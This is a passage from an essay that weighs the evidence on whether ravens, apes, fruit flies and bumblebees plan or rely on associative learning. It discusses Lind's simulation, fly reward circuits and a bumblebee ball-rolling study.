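Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens a similar problem in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017). Some birds of the crow family plan where to hide food, but this may be a specialised skill. Kabadayi and Osvath therefore tested ravens on tool use, which is rare in ravens, and on bartering, which nobody has seen them do in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one task they learned to open a box of food with a stone, and in the other to give a person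 a particular token in return for food. They also learned that certain other objects were useless.

The ravens next saw the food box when they had no stone, or met the person when they had no token. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose from a tray holding the useful item and three useless ones. In two of the experiments, the tray also held a piece of less attractive food that they could eat straight away.

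| On the tray with the useless objects | Delay before use | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful item | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| Useful item | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Useful item and small food | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Useful item and small food | None | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens usually later used the item they had chosen. Every bird chose the useful item on the first trial of each task, before it could have learned anything from the tests. A bird choosing at random from four objects would get all eight of these first trials right about once in 65,000 attempts.

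Kabadayi and Osvath also considered whether the ravens simply liked the stone and the token. They argued that, if so, the ravens should have chosen these items equally often whatever the delay. But when the small food was on the tray, the ravens chose the useful item about 73% of the time with a 15-minute delay and every time with no delay.

### How a tool can become valuable

Both research groups had taught their animals to get food with the objects they would later have to choose. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Johan Lind of Stockholm University simulated both studies to test whether this training was enough to explain the choices.

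Lind's simulated animal keeps two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of doing a certain thing with an object, such as taking the token. The other, *w*, is the value of coming across an object at all. Suppose the animal does something with one object and then encounters another. Both numbers for the first object move towards the value of the second:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the second object's inborn value (6 for good food, 0 for a token or a person), w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.2.

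In training, the raven takes the token, faces a person, hands over the token and gets food. On the first trial, the food raises the value of facing the person to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second, taking the token leads to facing the person, which now has a value of 1.2, so the token's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. The ravens had 35 of these trials. If all of them succeeded, and we ignore the model's small penalty for each action, the token's value would reach about 5.98, almost as high as the food's. This is conditioned reinforcement, which also gave value to the doors in the two-room maze.

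The useless objects lose value in the meantime. The value of taking any object starts at 1, and Lind assumed that the ravens had handled the useless ones five times without reward, which lowers it to about 0.33. The model chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^v. For a token and three useless objects, this gives

e^5.98 / (e^5.98 + 3e^0.33) ≈ 0.99

The simulated raven therefore takes the token about 99% of the time, much like the real ravens. It does so on its first test because the token became valuable in training. It never predicts that someone will come and ask for the token. A longer delay makes little difference, since the learned values last. A dog that has learned to put toys in a basket for a treat still knows how to do it the next day.

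Lind simulated 500 animals in each study, with the same learning settings. They chose the useful objects well above chance, and the simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as in the real studies. The real apes had less training than the ravens and had not learned beforehand that the other objects were useless.

The simulation also reproduced the difference between the experiments with and without a delay, which Kabadayi and Osvath used to argue against mere liking. With a delay, taking the useful item was followed by food only some of the time, and never straight away. Without a delay, it led to food at once on every trial, so the value of taking it rose. The ravens also did the experiment without a delay last, when they had the most practice. A liking for the token can explain the difference, but only if it keeps changing with experience.

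The model failed to reproduce the results of either study when Lind removed *w*. Taking a token never brings food directly, so without conditioned reinforcement the simulated ravens came to prefer the small food.

### Where the simulation falls short

The simulation matches the real ravens poorly in a few places. Real ravens chose the stone more often than simulated ones. Lind thinks this may be because they had grown up with people and had experience of many objects and tests. Simulated ravens almost never took the small food instead of the token, whereas real ravens took it on 15 of 56 trials when there was a delay. Lind set the value of the small food at 2 and the good food at 6, but nobody had measured how much the ravens liked either.

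The largest mismatch was in the test with no apparatus to use the tool on, where simulated apes brought the tool back more often than real ones did. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the difference, and that the long gap between picking it up and getting the reward may have made the link hard to learn. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if we can adjust the penalties after seeing the results, the model will fit a wide range of results and a good fit will be weak evidence for it. Lind deserves credit for using the same learning settings in all the main simulations, but compared them with only a few averages, which a planner with imperfect memory and patience could probably produce too.

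The model does not cover scrub jays and Eurasian jays, which seem to store food for a hunger they don't yet feel. It does not include hunger or other changing needs, although Lind thinks they could be added.

Some apes have also failed when a simple version of the model would predict success. Dufour and Sterck gave chimpanzees much practice at swapping an object for food, but the chimpanzees did not collect that object when the swap was an hour away. Osvath and Persson argue that apes therefore do not just pick up whatever has earned them the most food. A defender of Lind could reply that nobody was present when the chimpanzees had to collect the object, and that it had value for them only when there was someone to give it to. Osvath and Persson tested this possibility with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, and found that both species could save the object for a later swap, whether a person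 offered it on a tray or it was lying on the floor. The earlier failure is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side.

Monkeys are a more serious problem for Lind's explanation. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed at delayed swaps, and long-tailed macaques saved a tool only after extensive training. Monkeys can certainly learn through conditioned reinforcement, so something else must explain why apes and ravens do better. Lind suggests looking at how species differ in attention, motivation and tendency to explore. That could be right, but the simulation does not test it.

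### Association and reasoning

Some of Lind's critics might accept that ravens learn about tokens by association and say that ravens still reason. In an experiment with rats, the association may link a situation, a response and its outcome, as in Blaisdell's diagram. Papineau and Heyes have questioned whether "associative" and "rational" are competing explanations, and Dickinson has suggested that a suitably arranged set of associations could carry out practical inference. If a raven takes a token because the token reminds it of the exchange and the food, and would leave the token if it no longer wanted the food, the token may still be a means even if the process is associative.

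This is a good reply to the view that association rules out reasoning, but it doesn't refute Lind's explanation. Lind's model stores a value for taking a token, but that value contains no record of the food. The simulated raven therefore treats tokens as rewarding in themselves, not as means in Camp and Shupe's sense.

Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn tendency. Lind points out that the simulated ravens meet this definition, even though the model cannot imagine any outcome. This seems a good reason to require more than the definition does. Lind claims only that the two planning studies cannot rule out an associative explanation, and the simulation does not show that real ravens don't plan.

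### An object that has never earned food

A better test would use objects that have never come with a reward. For example, researchers could let an ape play with a stiff rod and a floppy one, without giving it food. Later they would show it a new apparatus containing food that only a stiff rod could push out. The ape would then go to another room, out of sight of the apparatus, and choose one object to bring back. Only its first choice would count, because once that choice was rewarded, the ape could associate the rod with food.

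The ape might simply prefer stiff rods, so other apes should get an apparatus that works only with the floppy one. The researchers could also include a useless object that had often earned the ape food, so that stored value would favour the wrong choice. Once an ape had succeeded, they could let it see them block the opening for the rod. If it had been bringing the rod as a means, it should stop at once, whereas Lind's simulated animal would stop only after several unrewarded attempts.

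Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes produce tools for future use*, came closer to this than the earlier planning studies by testing whether apes would make tools before they could reach the food. The apes needed eight tools, one or none, depending on the condition, and they prepared tools in advance. Varying the number is a useful control, because an ape that just enjoyed making tools would have no reason to make more when it needed more. But past rewards can make toolmaking valuable to an ape, just as they can make a finished tool valuable.

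*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes a test that controls for reward more directly. Chimpanzees and bonobos could pull one of two strings with food at the far end, but one string had a gap in the middle. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learned to pull the unbroken one. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top of it, directly above the real ones. The visual cue was very similar and the right choice earned the same reward, but none of the apes solved this version in 100 trials. If they had only learned which pattern went with food, they should have solved both versions.

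This suggests that apes treat a gap in a string as a break in a necessary connection. However, the apes may have found it harder to relate the strings on the lid to the food, and most children under six could not use those strings either unless they had already solved the ordinary version. Apes that chose correctly with strings or cloth chose at chance with wooden canes, although they had only six trials. As in other string tasks, an ape may simply treat the string as part of the food and grab it.

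Orangutans have spat water into a tube until a peanut at the bottom floated within reach, which is harder to explain in this way. Manrique and Call (2011), in *Spontaneous use of tools as straws in great apes*, count this among the most creative uses of tools by apes. Seeing the peanut rise could have rewarded each mouthful, as researchers have suggested for rooks that drop stones into water, but this leaves the first mouthful unexplained. In 2022, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues also reported that orangutans could solve the problem without visual feedback.

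In a more recent experiment at a Ugandan sanctuary, chimpanzees received clues about which of two boxes held food. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* reports that they appeared to change their minds according to how strong the evidence was. An animal needs something like this ability to abandon a means when it learns that the means no longer works. But the chimpanzees were revising their views about where the food was, and did not have to work out how to get it.

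The peanut problem is probably the best evidence here that an ape can find a means that past reward had not already made attractive. It does not meet Köhler's harder test, because the orangutan has the tube in front of it and does not have to fetch anything for later use.

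## Fruit flies: goals without known means

Researchers gave apes and ravens tool problems because they suspected that these animals could plan, but most experiments on fruit flies were designed to find out how a small brain learns. As a result, there is strong evidence for the first part of paul_dfr's claim, that flies learn from reward, but little for the second, that they cannot plan.

### Matching choices to rewards

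In the standard odour procedure, experimenters decide when a fly meets each odour. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, let individual flies choose between two odours. A fly starts in clean air in one arm of a Y-shaped arena, and each of the other two arms contains one of the odours. When the fly reaches the end of an odour arm, it may get half a second of red light, which activates its sugar-sensing neurons. That arm then fills with clean air and the next choice begins. Because the fly never eats, it doesn't get full and will make hundreds of choices.

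On each trial, each odour had its own chance of making a reward available, and the reward stayed available until the fly collected it. The longer a fly went without choosing an odour, the more likely that odour was to have a reward. Janelia's *Fruit flies offer clues to how brains make reward-based decisions* (2023), a news article from the institute that did the work, compares the situation to that of a record collector who mostly goes to the best shop but occasionally tries another in case something good has come in.

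Eighteen flies made three blocks of 80 choices, with new chances in each block. They roughly followed the *matching law*, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated in 1961:

choices of A / choices of B = rewards from A / rewards from B

A fly that got 30 rewards from A and 10 from B would choose A about three times as often as B. The flies' choices depended on many earlier trials, not just on whether the last choice was rewarded. After the chances of reward changed, their choices took 15 to 20 trials to settle.

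The learning takes place in the mushroom body, a part of the brain where each odour activates its own set of cells. These cells connect to output neurons that influence whether the fly accepts the odour or turns back. In the rule that best explained the flies' behaviour, the strength of a connection, w, changes after each choice by

Δw = η × S × [R − E(R)]

S is the activity of the odour's cells, R is the reward, E(R) is the fly's recent average reward and η sets the speed of learning. In flies η is negative, because these output neurons promote rejection. An above-average reward weakens the connection and so makes the fly more likely to accept the odour next time.

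This rule produces matching because the connections settle only when both odours yield the average reward per choice. Then rewards from A / choices of A = rewards from B / choices of B, which is the matching law rearranged. Without E(R), the connections could only weaken, and the fly would end up choosing both odours about equally. Rajagopalan and colleagues tested this by activating the flies' dopamine neurons directly, bypassing any earlier step that subtracts the expected reward. With reward chances of 80% and 20%, these flies showed no significant preference, whereas flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons showed one. Dopamine neurons therefore seem to signal how a reward compares with what the fly expected, much like δ in the mouse's brain.

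The "expectation" here is a running average of reward, with no information about sugar. *Reward foraging task and model-based analysis reveal how fruit flies learn value* (Seidenbecher, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) also explains flies' choices with stored values, which fade for options a fly has stopped choosing.

Flies can also pass value from one odour to another. In *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, Yamada, Bushey and colleagues (2023) paired an odour with sugar. A day later, they presented a new odour followed by the old one five times without sugar, and the flies came to prefer the new odour. This is conditioned reinforcement, and the researchers identified much of the neural circuit behind it. A single type of neuron connects the region that stores the lasting sugar memory to dopamine neurons elsewhere, so the old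 odour can trigger dopamine release by itself. A fly could therefore follow a series of odours to food without treating any of them as a means.

### A goal direction in the brain

Flies also have target states that researchers can locate in their brains. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place on a floating ball, inside a screen that showed one bright bar. The bar moved as the fly turned, like a distant landmark. Flies often pick an apparently arbitrary direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths.

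A ring of compass neurons (called EPG) tracks which way the fly is facing. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and it moves round as the fly turns. A second group, the FC2 neurons, has a similar patch of activity that tracks where the fly is trying to go. The researchers tested this by suddenly shifting the bar by 90° and holding it there for two seconds. The compass activity shifted by about 90° too, but the FC2 activity stayed where it was, and the fly then turned back to its old course.

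The researchers next used a laser to activate FC2 neurons in one of two places. Flies turned and held a steady direction for each place, and the two directions differed by 166° on average, close to the roughly 180° the researchers had predicted.

A third group, the PFL3 neurons, receives both signals and steers the fly. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (Mitchell and Webb, 2026) describes the principle. Suppose the goal is north. The goal neurons select two steering neurons. One turns the fly left and responds most when it faces north-east. The other turns the fly right and responds most when it faces north-west. If each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the fly's heading, a fly facing 30° east of north gets a response of cos 15° ≈ 0.97 from the first and cos 75° ≈ 0.26 from the second. The fly turns left until the two responses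 are equal, which happens when it faces north.

The stored direction is a target state, and the fly's brain keeps it separate from the fly's actual heading, as Camp and Shupe require. Unlike the goose that continues its rolling motion after the egg is gone, the fly corrects its heading when something pushes it off course.

However, the direction would be a means only if it served some further end, and nothing in this circuit links it to one. Walking straight may be a good way to leave a place with no food, but that could explain why selection favoured the behaviour without being the fly's own goal. The flies in the laser experiment pursued a direction that served no purpose of theirs.

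### The way back to an odour

A direction that leads back to the smell of food is a better candidate for a means. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, put flies on a ball in the dark, with a steady wind and a virtual corridor of cider vinegar odour 50 mm wide. The flies followed the corridor by weaving in and out along one edge. They spent most of their time outside it, sometimes wandering hundreds of millimetres away. Although nothing they could sense there indicated where the odour was, they came back by a shorter, more direct path than they had taken out.

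After some flies had tracked a slanting corridor for ten minutes, the researchers removed it while the flies were outside it. The flies headed in the direction that had taken them back to the edge before, and kept going well past where the edge had been. They apparently remembered the direction but not the distance. In recordings from other flies, FC2 activity pointed towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Flies were worse at returning when the researchers silenced these neurons.

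Siliciano and colleagues can explain the fly's returns with a simpler process than turning left *in order to* reach the odour. In their model, each time the fly enters the odour, it mixes its present heading into a stored return direction, which it follows when it is next outside. This process requires no information about what the direction leads to.

One experiment looks like contingency degradation. The researchers replayed a fly's earlier sequence of odour encounters regardless of where it walked, and the fly soon lost its preference for the old return direction. A fly that understood that its heading no longer mattered would lose this preference, but so would the simulated fly, because each badly timed encounter replaces part of the stored direction with whatever heading the fly has at the time.

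Siliciano and colleagues regard the odour as a guide to its source, not the final goal. They are probably right about the behaviour's purpose, but flies also tracked a corridor across the wind as its odour grew weaker, which is a poor way to find food. The flies may simply not notice gradual changes. Nobody in these experiments made the food unattractive to see whether the fly would give up its stored direction.

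### Sugar without the odour

Warnecke, Schweizer and colleagues (2026), in *Re-exposure to reward re-evaluates related memories*, came closer to a devaluation test. They trained hungry flies to associate an odour with sucrose, and three hours later put them in a vial with sucrose and no odour for five minutes. When they tested the flies three hours after that, or the next day, the flies' preference for the odour had dropped. Flies trained to associate two odours with sucrose lost their preference for both. The preference did not drop when flies were given sucrose before training, or when the sucrose in the vial was replaced with ordinary fly food or arabinose, a sugar that tastes sweet to flies but gives them no calories.

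This resembles the experiment in which rats drank their fill of one flavour and then pressed less for it. The rats were only temporarily sated, though, and the flies still showed the effect a day later. *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila* notes that feeding flies until they are full after training suppresses their performance, but fullness would not easily explain why ordinary food had no effect here.

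There are reasons not to call this devaluation in the sense used for rats. The odour was a signal that came before sugar, not an action the fly took to get it, and animals can approach a signal regardless of what approaching achieves, as the pigeon did when it restarted its pecking. Warnecke and colleagues also did nothing to make sucrose unpleasant, and a fly given some free sugar has no obvious reason to want sugar less the next day.

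The procedure may be more like giving rats free food, because it shows the fly that sugar can come without the odour. This would explain why the old preference survived when the researchers paired the sucrose in the vial with a new odour, since the new odour could then account for the sugar. It is less clear why the preference also survived when flies found sucrose without any odour in the tubes of the T-maze. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on whether flies expect to find sugar in a particular place.

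The results with ordinary food and arabinose suggest that flies remember which reward an odour came with. But the flies in these experiments all learned about sucrose, and only what they ate afterwards varied. Eating sucrose might therefore suppress every learned preference. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that flies that have eaten sucrose still prefer an odour paired with some other reward.

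Schleyer, Miura and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila*, trained fruit fly larvae to associate an odour with either fructose or aspartic acid (an amino acid), at concentrations the larvae found equally rewarding. They then tested the larvae on a surface containing one of the two rewards. Larvae stopped approaching the odour if the surface contained the reward they had learned about, but kept about 68% of their preference if it contained the other. If the larvae had stored only how rewarding the odour was, the two surfaces would have had the same effect, so their brains, which have about 10,000 neurons, must store something about which reward to expect.

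Even this doesn't require looking ahead. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* describes how the reward signal present during a test could override the effect of a learned odour on the output neurons. If each kind of reward had its own channel, a subtraction in each would be enough.

Hunger has a similar effect. *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* reports that flies use memories of sugar when hungry and memories of water when thirsty. The mechanism described in *A Fly's Eye View of Natural and Drug Reward* is simpler than that of a rat choosing the chain for its drink, though the behavior looks similar. Certain dopamine neurons block sugar memories in a fed fly, and a hunger signal silences those neurons. Stimulating the hunger signal makes fed flies perform like hungry ones. On Burton and Balleine's account of rats, such a direct response to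 need is typical of habits.

### Linking two odours

The best evidence that flies can combine facts they learned separately comes from a procedure called *sensory preconditioning*. In *Higher-order unimodal olfactory sensory preconditioning in Drosophila*, Martinez-Cervantes, Shah and colleagues (2022) gave flies two odours one second apart, ten times, without reward or punishment. They then paired one of the odours with electric shocks. Afterwards, the flies also avoided the other odour, which had never been paired with a shock.

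A learner with only stored values should fail this test, because neither odour had any value when the two were paired. Martinez-Cervantes and colleagues conclude that flies infer the second odour's value from its link with the first. That may be right, but the shocked odour could also have reactivated the brain's response to its partner during the shocks, so that both lost value at once and the fly had nothing to infer when it was tested. A stored prediction linking the odours might also be enough to explain the result.

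The effect is also fragile. It disappeared when the odours were 30 seconds apart, and Yamada and colleagues did not find it when they used sugar instead of shocks. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* reports no sensory preconditioning in larvae, but adds that different odours, timing or numbers of trials might reveal it.

### Tests that flies have not had

Flies have not clearly failed any of the three tests from the two-room maze. Larvae pass a version of devaluation in which the reward's presence makes searching pointless, and Warnecke's adult flies gave an ambiguous result, but both experiments used a signal rather than an action. Adult flies have combined two facts in the simplest case, which involved shocks, but not in anything like the token problem. Nobody seems to have given flies the test in which the foods change rooms. Rajagopalan's flies faced changing rewards, but they learned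 about each change by making the choice again, which even the simplest learner can do.

The claim that flies cannot plan therefore rests mostly on an absence of evidence. How much a failed test would add depends on how likely a planning fly would be to pass it. Suppose animals that can plan pass a test 90% of the time, and other animals pass it 5% of the time. A failure is then 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely if flies can't plan as if they can, which makes it good evidence that they can't. If the test is so awkward for flies that planners would pass only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and a failure is almost no evidence.

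Testing flies' actions is likely to be difficult. Hernandez, Le and colleagues (2025) note in *Shaping of olfactory responses by taste in a new assay* that flies can learn to turn left or right for sucrose, but that the results vary a lot and show a pattern only in well-rested flies. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter has not devalued the outcome enough.

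A better experiment could combine Siliciano's virtual odours with recordings from the goal neurons. Walking in one direction would bring odour A, then odour C, then a drop of sugar solution. Walking in another would bring odour B, then odour D, then a different food that the fly likes about as much. Away from the ball, the researchers would pair one of the foods with electric shocks until the fly refused it but still ate the other. They would then put the fly back on the ball in clean air, with no food, and record the first direction it chose. Other flies would get the same food without shocks, to check whether free food alone changed their preferences, as it did in Warnecke's experiment.

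A fly that switched direction would be acting on what its walking led to, but it could do this with only a successor representation. The researchers would therefore take a new group of flies and leave both foods attractive, but hold each fly still and give it odour C followed by nothing, and odour D followed by food as before. A planner should now avoid the first direction, because it leads to A, A leads to C, and C no longer leads to food. A fly relying on stored values or stored forecasts should not avoid it until it has walked that way again. Testing some flies immediately and others after several hours' rest would help to show whether they worked out which way to go when choosing or beforehand, by replay.

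The FC2 neurons might reveal the new goal before the fly took a step towards it. If they kept signalling the old direction after the fly had refused the food or clearly learned that C was now useless, paul_dfr would have some real evidence that flies cannot plan, at least in this task.

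## Bees and jumping spiders: new routes to a known goal

Fruit flies may be a poor guide to other insects. Researchers chose them because they breed quickly and their genes are easy to alter. An insect that must find its way home or stock a nest with food may need abilities that a fly doesn't.

Philosophers have more often generalised from a wasp. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* carries a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the nest before dragging the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the usual version of the story, she does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, forty times in one case. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition, and Dennett helped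 make the wasp a standard example of rigid insect behaviour.

In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story of the wasp that inspects its burrow again each time its cricket is moved to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, but when he tried wasps from another colony, they dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later observers also saw wasps break the routine, but writers who retold the story mostly left out these exceptions. A wasp that skips the inspection may not understand its purpose, since responses often fade with repetition. Still, an insect's most rigid behavior is poor evidence about its own species, and even poorer evidence about insects in general.

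Bumblebees illustrate this better, because bees of a single species have failed badly at two problems and done surprisingly well at a third.

### Strings and tabs

In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) taught bumblebees that blue artificial flowers held sugar water. They then put the flowers under a small transparent table, each with a string that stuck out at the edge, so that a bee could get a drink by pulling the string. None of the 291 bees pulled the string in its first five-minute attempt. They mostly tried to reach the flower through the top of the table.

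Two of 25 bees succeeded on a second attempt. Both were unusually exploratory and moved the string by accident while trying to get at the flower. No other bee succeeded, although 110 in all had a second attempt. In a separate experiment, 165 bees could forage at the table over five days, some of them up to 18 times, but none learned to pull the string.

The researchers trained bees by covering half of the flower, then three-quarters, then all of it, and finally moving it two centimetres further in. This worked for 23 of 40 bees and took about five hours per bee. To find out what trained bees had learned, the researchers gave 15 of them a string attached to a colourless cap of sugar water instead of a blue flower. Only two got the sugar, and the others never started pulling. After twenty more successful pulls with blue flowers, 11 of the same 15 bees got the sugar from the colourless cap.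 So at first most bees pulled only when they could see something blue. With practice, the string itself may have become attractive, much like the landmark on the way to food.

Bees without this training also failed when the string was coiled, so that the first tugs took up slack and didn't bring the flower closer. An animal that knew the string was attached to the flower could have kept pulling. For these bees, the reward for each tug seems to have been the sight of the flower approaching.

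Other bees learned by watching. After seeing a trained bee pull strings ten times, 15 of 25 observers got the sugar on their next attempt, taking about three minutes compared with 22 seconds for a practised bee. Most flew straight to the side of the table where they had seen the trained bee pull. When the string stuck out on a different side, none of them succeeded. They had apparently learned where to go by watching, then worked out how to pull the string by trial and error.

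These failures are weaker evidence against planning in bees than they seem. A planner can use only the facts in its model, and these bees had not learned that pulling a string moves whatever is attached to it. The planner in the token problem would also have failed without what it learned in the cage.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bumblebees a puzzle that some of them already partly understood. A drop of sugar solution lay on a yellow target under a clear lid. Pushing a red tab turned the lid and uncovered the sugar, but a blue tab blocked the red one, so a bee had to push the blue tab out of the way first.

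Three colonies had access to the closed boxes for three hours a day without a trained bee to watch, two for 12 days (36 hours) and the third for 24 days (72 hours). Each day began with half an hour at open boxes, so the bees knew where the sugar was. No bee opened a closed box. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but no bee did it again, and the bees gradually lost interest in the closed boxes. This was a fair chance to learn, since bumblebees in an earlier study worked as foragers for about eight days on average and never for more than 22.

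The researchers also had trouble training bees to act as demonstrators. The bees soon learned to push the red tab, which led to sugar, but they would not touch the blue one. They pushed at the blocked red tab, then gave up. The researchers put a second yellow target, with its own sugar, under the blue tab, and later removed it in stages while increasing the reward under the red tab. When bees lost interest, the researchers coaxed them back with boxes that were already open. Training took about two days, whereas bees had learned an earlier one-step box in several hours. Even fully trained bees often tried the red tab first.

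Moving the blue tab is the kind of intermediate state that Camp and Shupe describe, one that has no value in itself but is necessary for the end. In training, the bees moved the tab only after sugar was added as a reward for that step. Before then, they knew that pushing the red tab led to sugar, and the blue tab was directly in its path, yet they did not try to move the blue tab. This is stronger evidence against planning in bees than the string experiments are, although these bees had never learned that a blue tab could move.

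Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside the demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions, and five of them learned to open the box, though none of the five had ever received sugar for pushing the blue tab. Some demonstrators pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one, while others squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. All five learners had been paired with a demonstrator that squeezed past the tabs, and they tended to follow close behind her while she worked. Bridges and colleagues suggest that these bees in effect made the whole movement themselves and got sugar at the end of it. If so, they may have learned one action instead of a means and an end.

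The sample is too small to be sure of this. Ten observers had demonstrators that squeezed, and five had demonstrators that used the other technique. If the technique made no difference, all five learners would still come from the first group about 8% of the time (252 of the 3,003 ways to pick five bees from 15).

### A ball under a flower

In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which bumblebees did much better. The researchers adapted Köhler's problem for bees, replacing the banana with a blue flower on the ceiling and the crate with a small foam ball.

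The first experiment took place in a round chamber about 10 cm across and 3.2 cm high, according to Prisco's CNN report, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*. The ceiling was too low for a bee to fly and too high for it to reach from the floor. The floor had four pits that could hold the ball, one of them directly below the flower. A bee that rolled the ball into that pit could climb onto the ball and reach the flower. Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes, so it couldn't have learned the solution from an earlier success.

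About 75% of the bees that had been introduced to both the flower and the ball solved the problem. Prisco reports that bees introduced only to the flower, or to neither, could not solve it.

Loukola says in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) that bumblebees "love rolling balls", and he acknowledges that bees in the first experiment might have been playing and solved the task by chance. A bee rolling a ball around a small chamber for 15 minutes could easily drop it into the right pit. The bee could also steer by sight, pushing the ball whichever way brought it closer to something blue.

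The second experiment made both of these less likely. In one version, a wall hid the flower from the ball's starting point. The bee had to find the flower, go to the ball, bring it through a small opening in the wall and get it into the pit. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees (73%) succeeded. (Michigan Public reports about 80% for bees tested with barriers, but doesn't distinguish between the versions.) In the other version, bees had to move the ball past several barriers to reach the last compartment. Some were tested with no flower present, to check how far bees would move a ball for its own sake.

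In the third experiment, the chamber had two compartments, with the flower in one of them. The bees could see which one beforehand, but the flower was out of sight from where the ball started. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the study's public data record, counts a trial as a success if the ball went into the flower's compartment, so a bee that moved the ball at random would succeed about half the time. Raihani, who has a forthcoming book on animal intelligence, writes in the essay *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that the bees "overwhelmingly" took the ball to the correct side.

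The researchers also recorded how often each bee inspected the two compartments before moving the ball, and whether it corrected its course on the way. A bee could look at the flower, walk back to the ball and start pushing, so it had to remember where the flower was, but not necessarily for long. Lars Chittka, who studies bees and was not involved, compares this to noticing that a light bulb needs changing and fetching a ladder from another room. The comparison suits the hidden flower well, but a person fetches a ladder because it will let them reach higher, and we don't yet know whether the bee brings the ball for a similar reason.

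### What the bees had already learned

How impressive the result is depends on what the bees had done before the test, and the published descriptions of this differ. In University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". The university says they had learned two separate things, that the blue flower contained a reward and that the ball was harmless and could be moved. But the data record also lists "a combined interaction where bees displaced the ball to access reward". In this interaction, according to Prisco, the ball sat on top of the flower and the bee had to push it off to reach the sugar.

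Nobody had trained these bees to bring a ball to a flower or climb on a ball, but they had earned sugar by moving one. Raihani thinks they succeeded because of this learned association and could not have reasoned their way to the solution without it, since bees that missed this training never solved the problem. Loukola thinks the training played a smaller role, which was to get the bees used to the ball, because they are wary of new objects.

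The comparison groups cannot settle this, because the bees that knew only the flower had neither got used to the ball nor been rewarded for moving it. Either difference could explain why they failed. It would help to test bees that had learned about the flower and spent just as long with the ball, but had never received sugar for moving it.

Training rewarded the bees for moving the ball *away* from the flower, so Raihani's association can't be the whole explanation. If the bees had only repeated what had worked, they should have pushed the ball off in any direction. Something else must have made them move it towards the flower, even when the flower was out of sight in the third experiment.

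The bees' liking for the flower might be enough to explain their success. Suppose sugar has taught a bee to like handling the ball and being near anything blue. It remembers where the blue flower is and heads there, rolling the ball along. When the ball drops into the pit, climbing onto it brings the bee even closer to the flower. This bee would pass all three experiments without representing the ball as a means of reaching the flower. Epstein explained his pigeons' success similarly, as separate skills that happened to fit together, although those birds had also learned to climb.

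This explanation fits the experiment awkwardly, because a bee that mainly wanted to be near the flower could get there faster without the ball, and the ball had to go through a small opening and into a particular pit. But the explanation is simple enough that experimenters should try to rule it out.

The researchers conclude that the bees' actions were goal-directed and did not come from associations driven by perceptual feedback. The result with the hidden flower is good evidence against the kind of feedback that Alem and colleagues found with strings, where the bee could see the flower coming closer. It is weaker evidence against associations in general, and it does not show that the behaviour was goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. That would require a test in which sugar lost its appeal or the ball stopped being useful.

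One such test would use a second object that bees could move but not stand on. Pigeons failed a test like this when they pushed both of Cook and Fowler's boxes. In Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*, Bhambore describes something similar as a next step. A simpler test would lower the ceiling until bees could reach the flower from the floor. A bee that had been using the ball as a step should then leave it alone, while a bee that just liked balls and flowers should still bring it.

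A few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from the flower without using the ball. Bhambore calls this cheating, and the team did not count it as success or report it in the paper. The behavior suggests that, for these bees, getting to the flower was the end and the ball was optional, which is the sort of independence between means and ends that Hurley asks for. But these bees may never have taken an interest in the ball, in which case they didn't exchange one means for another.

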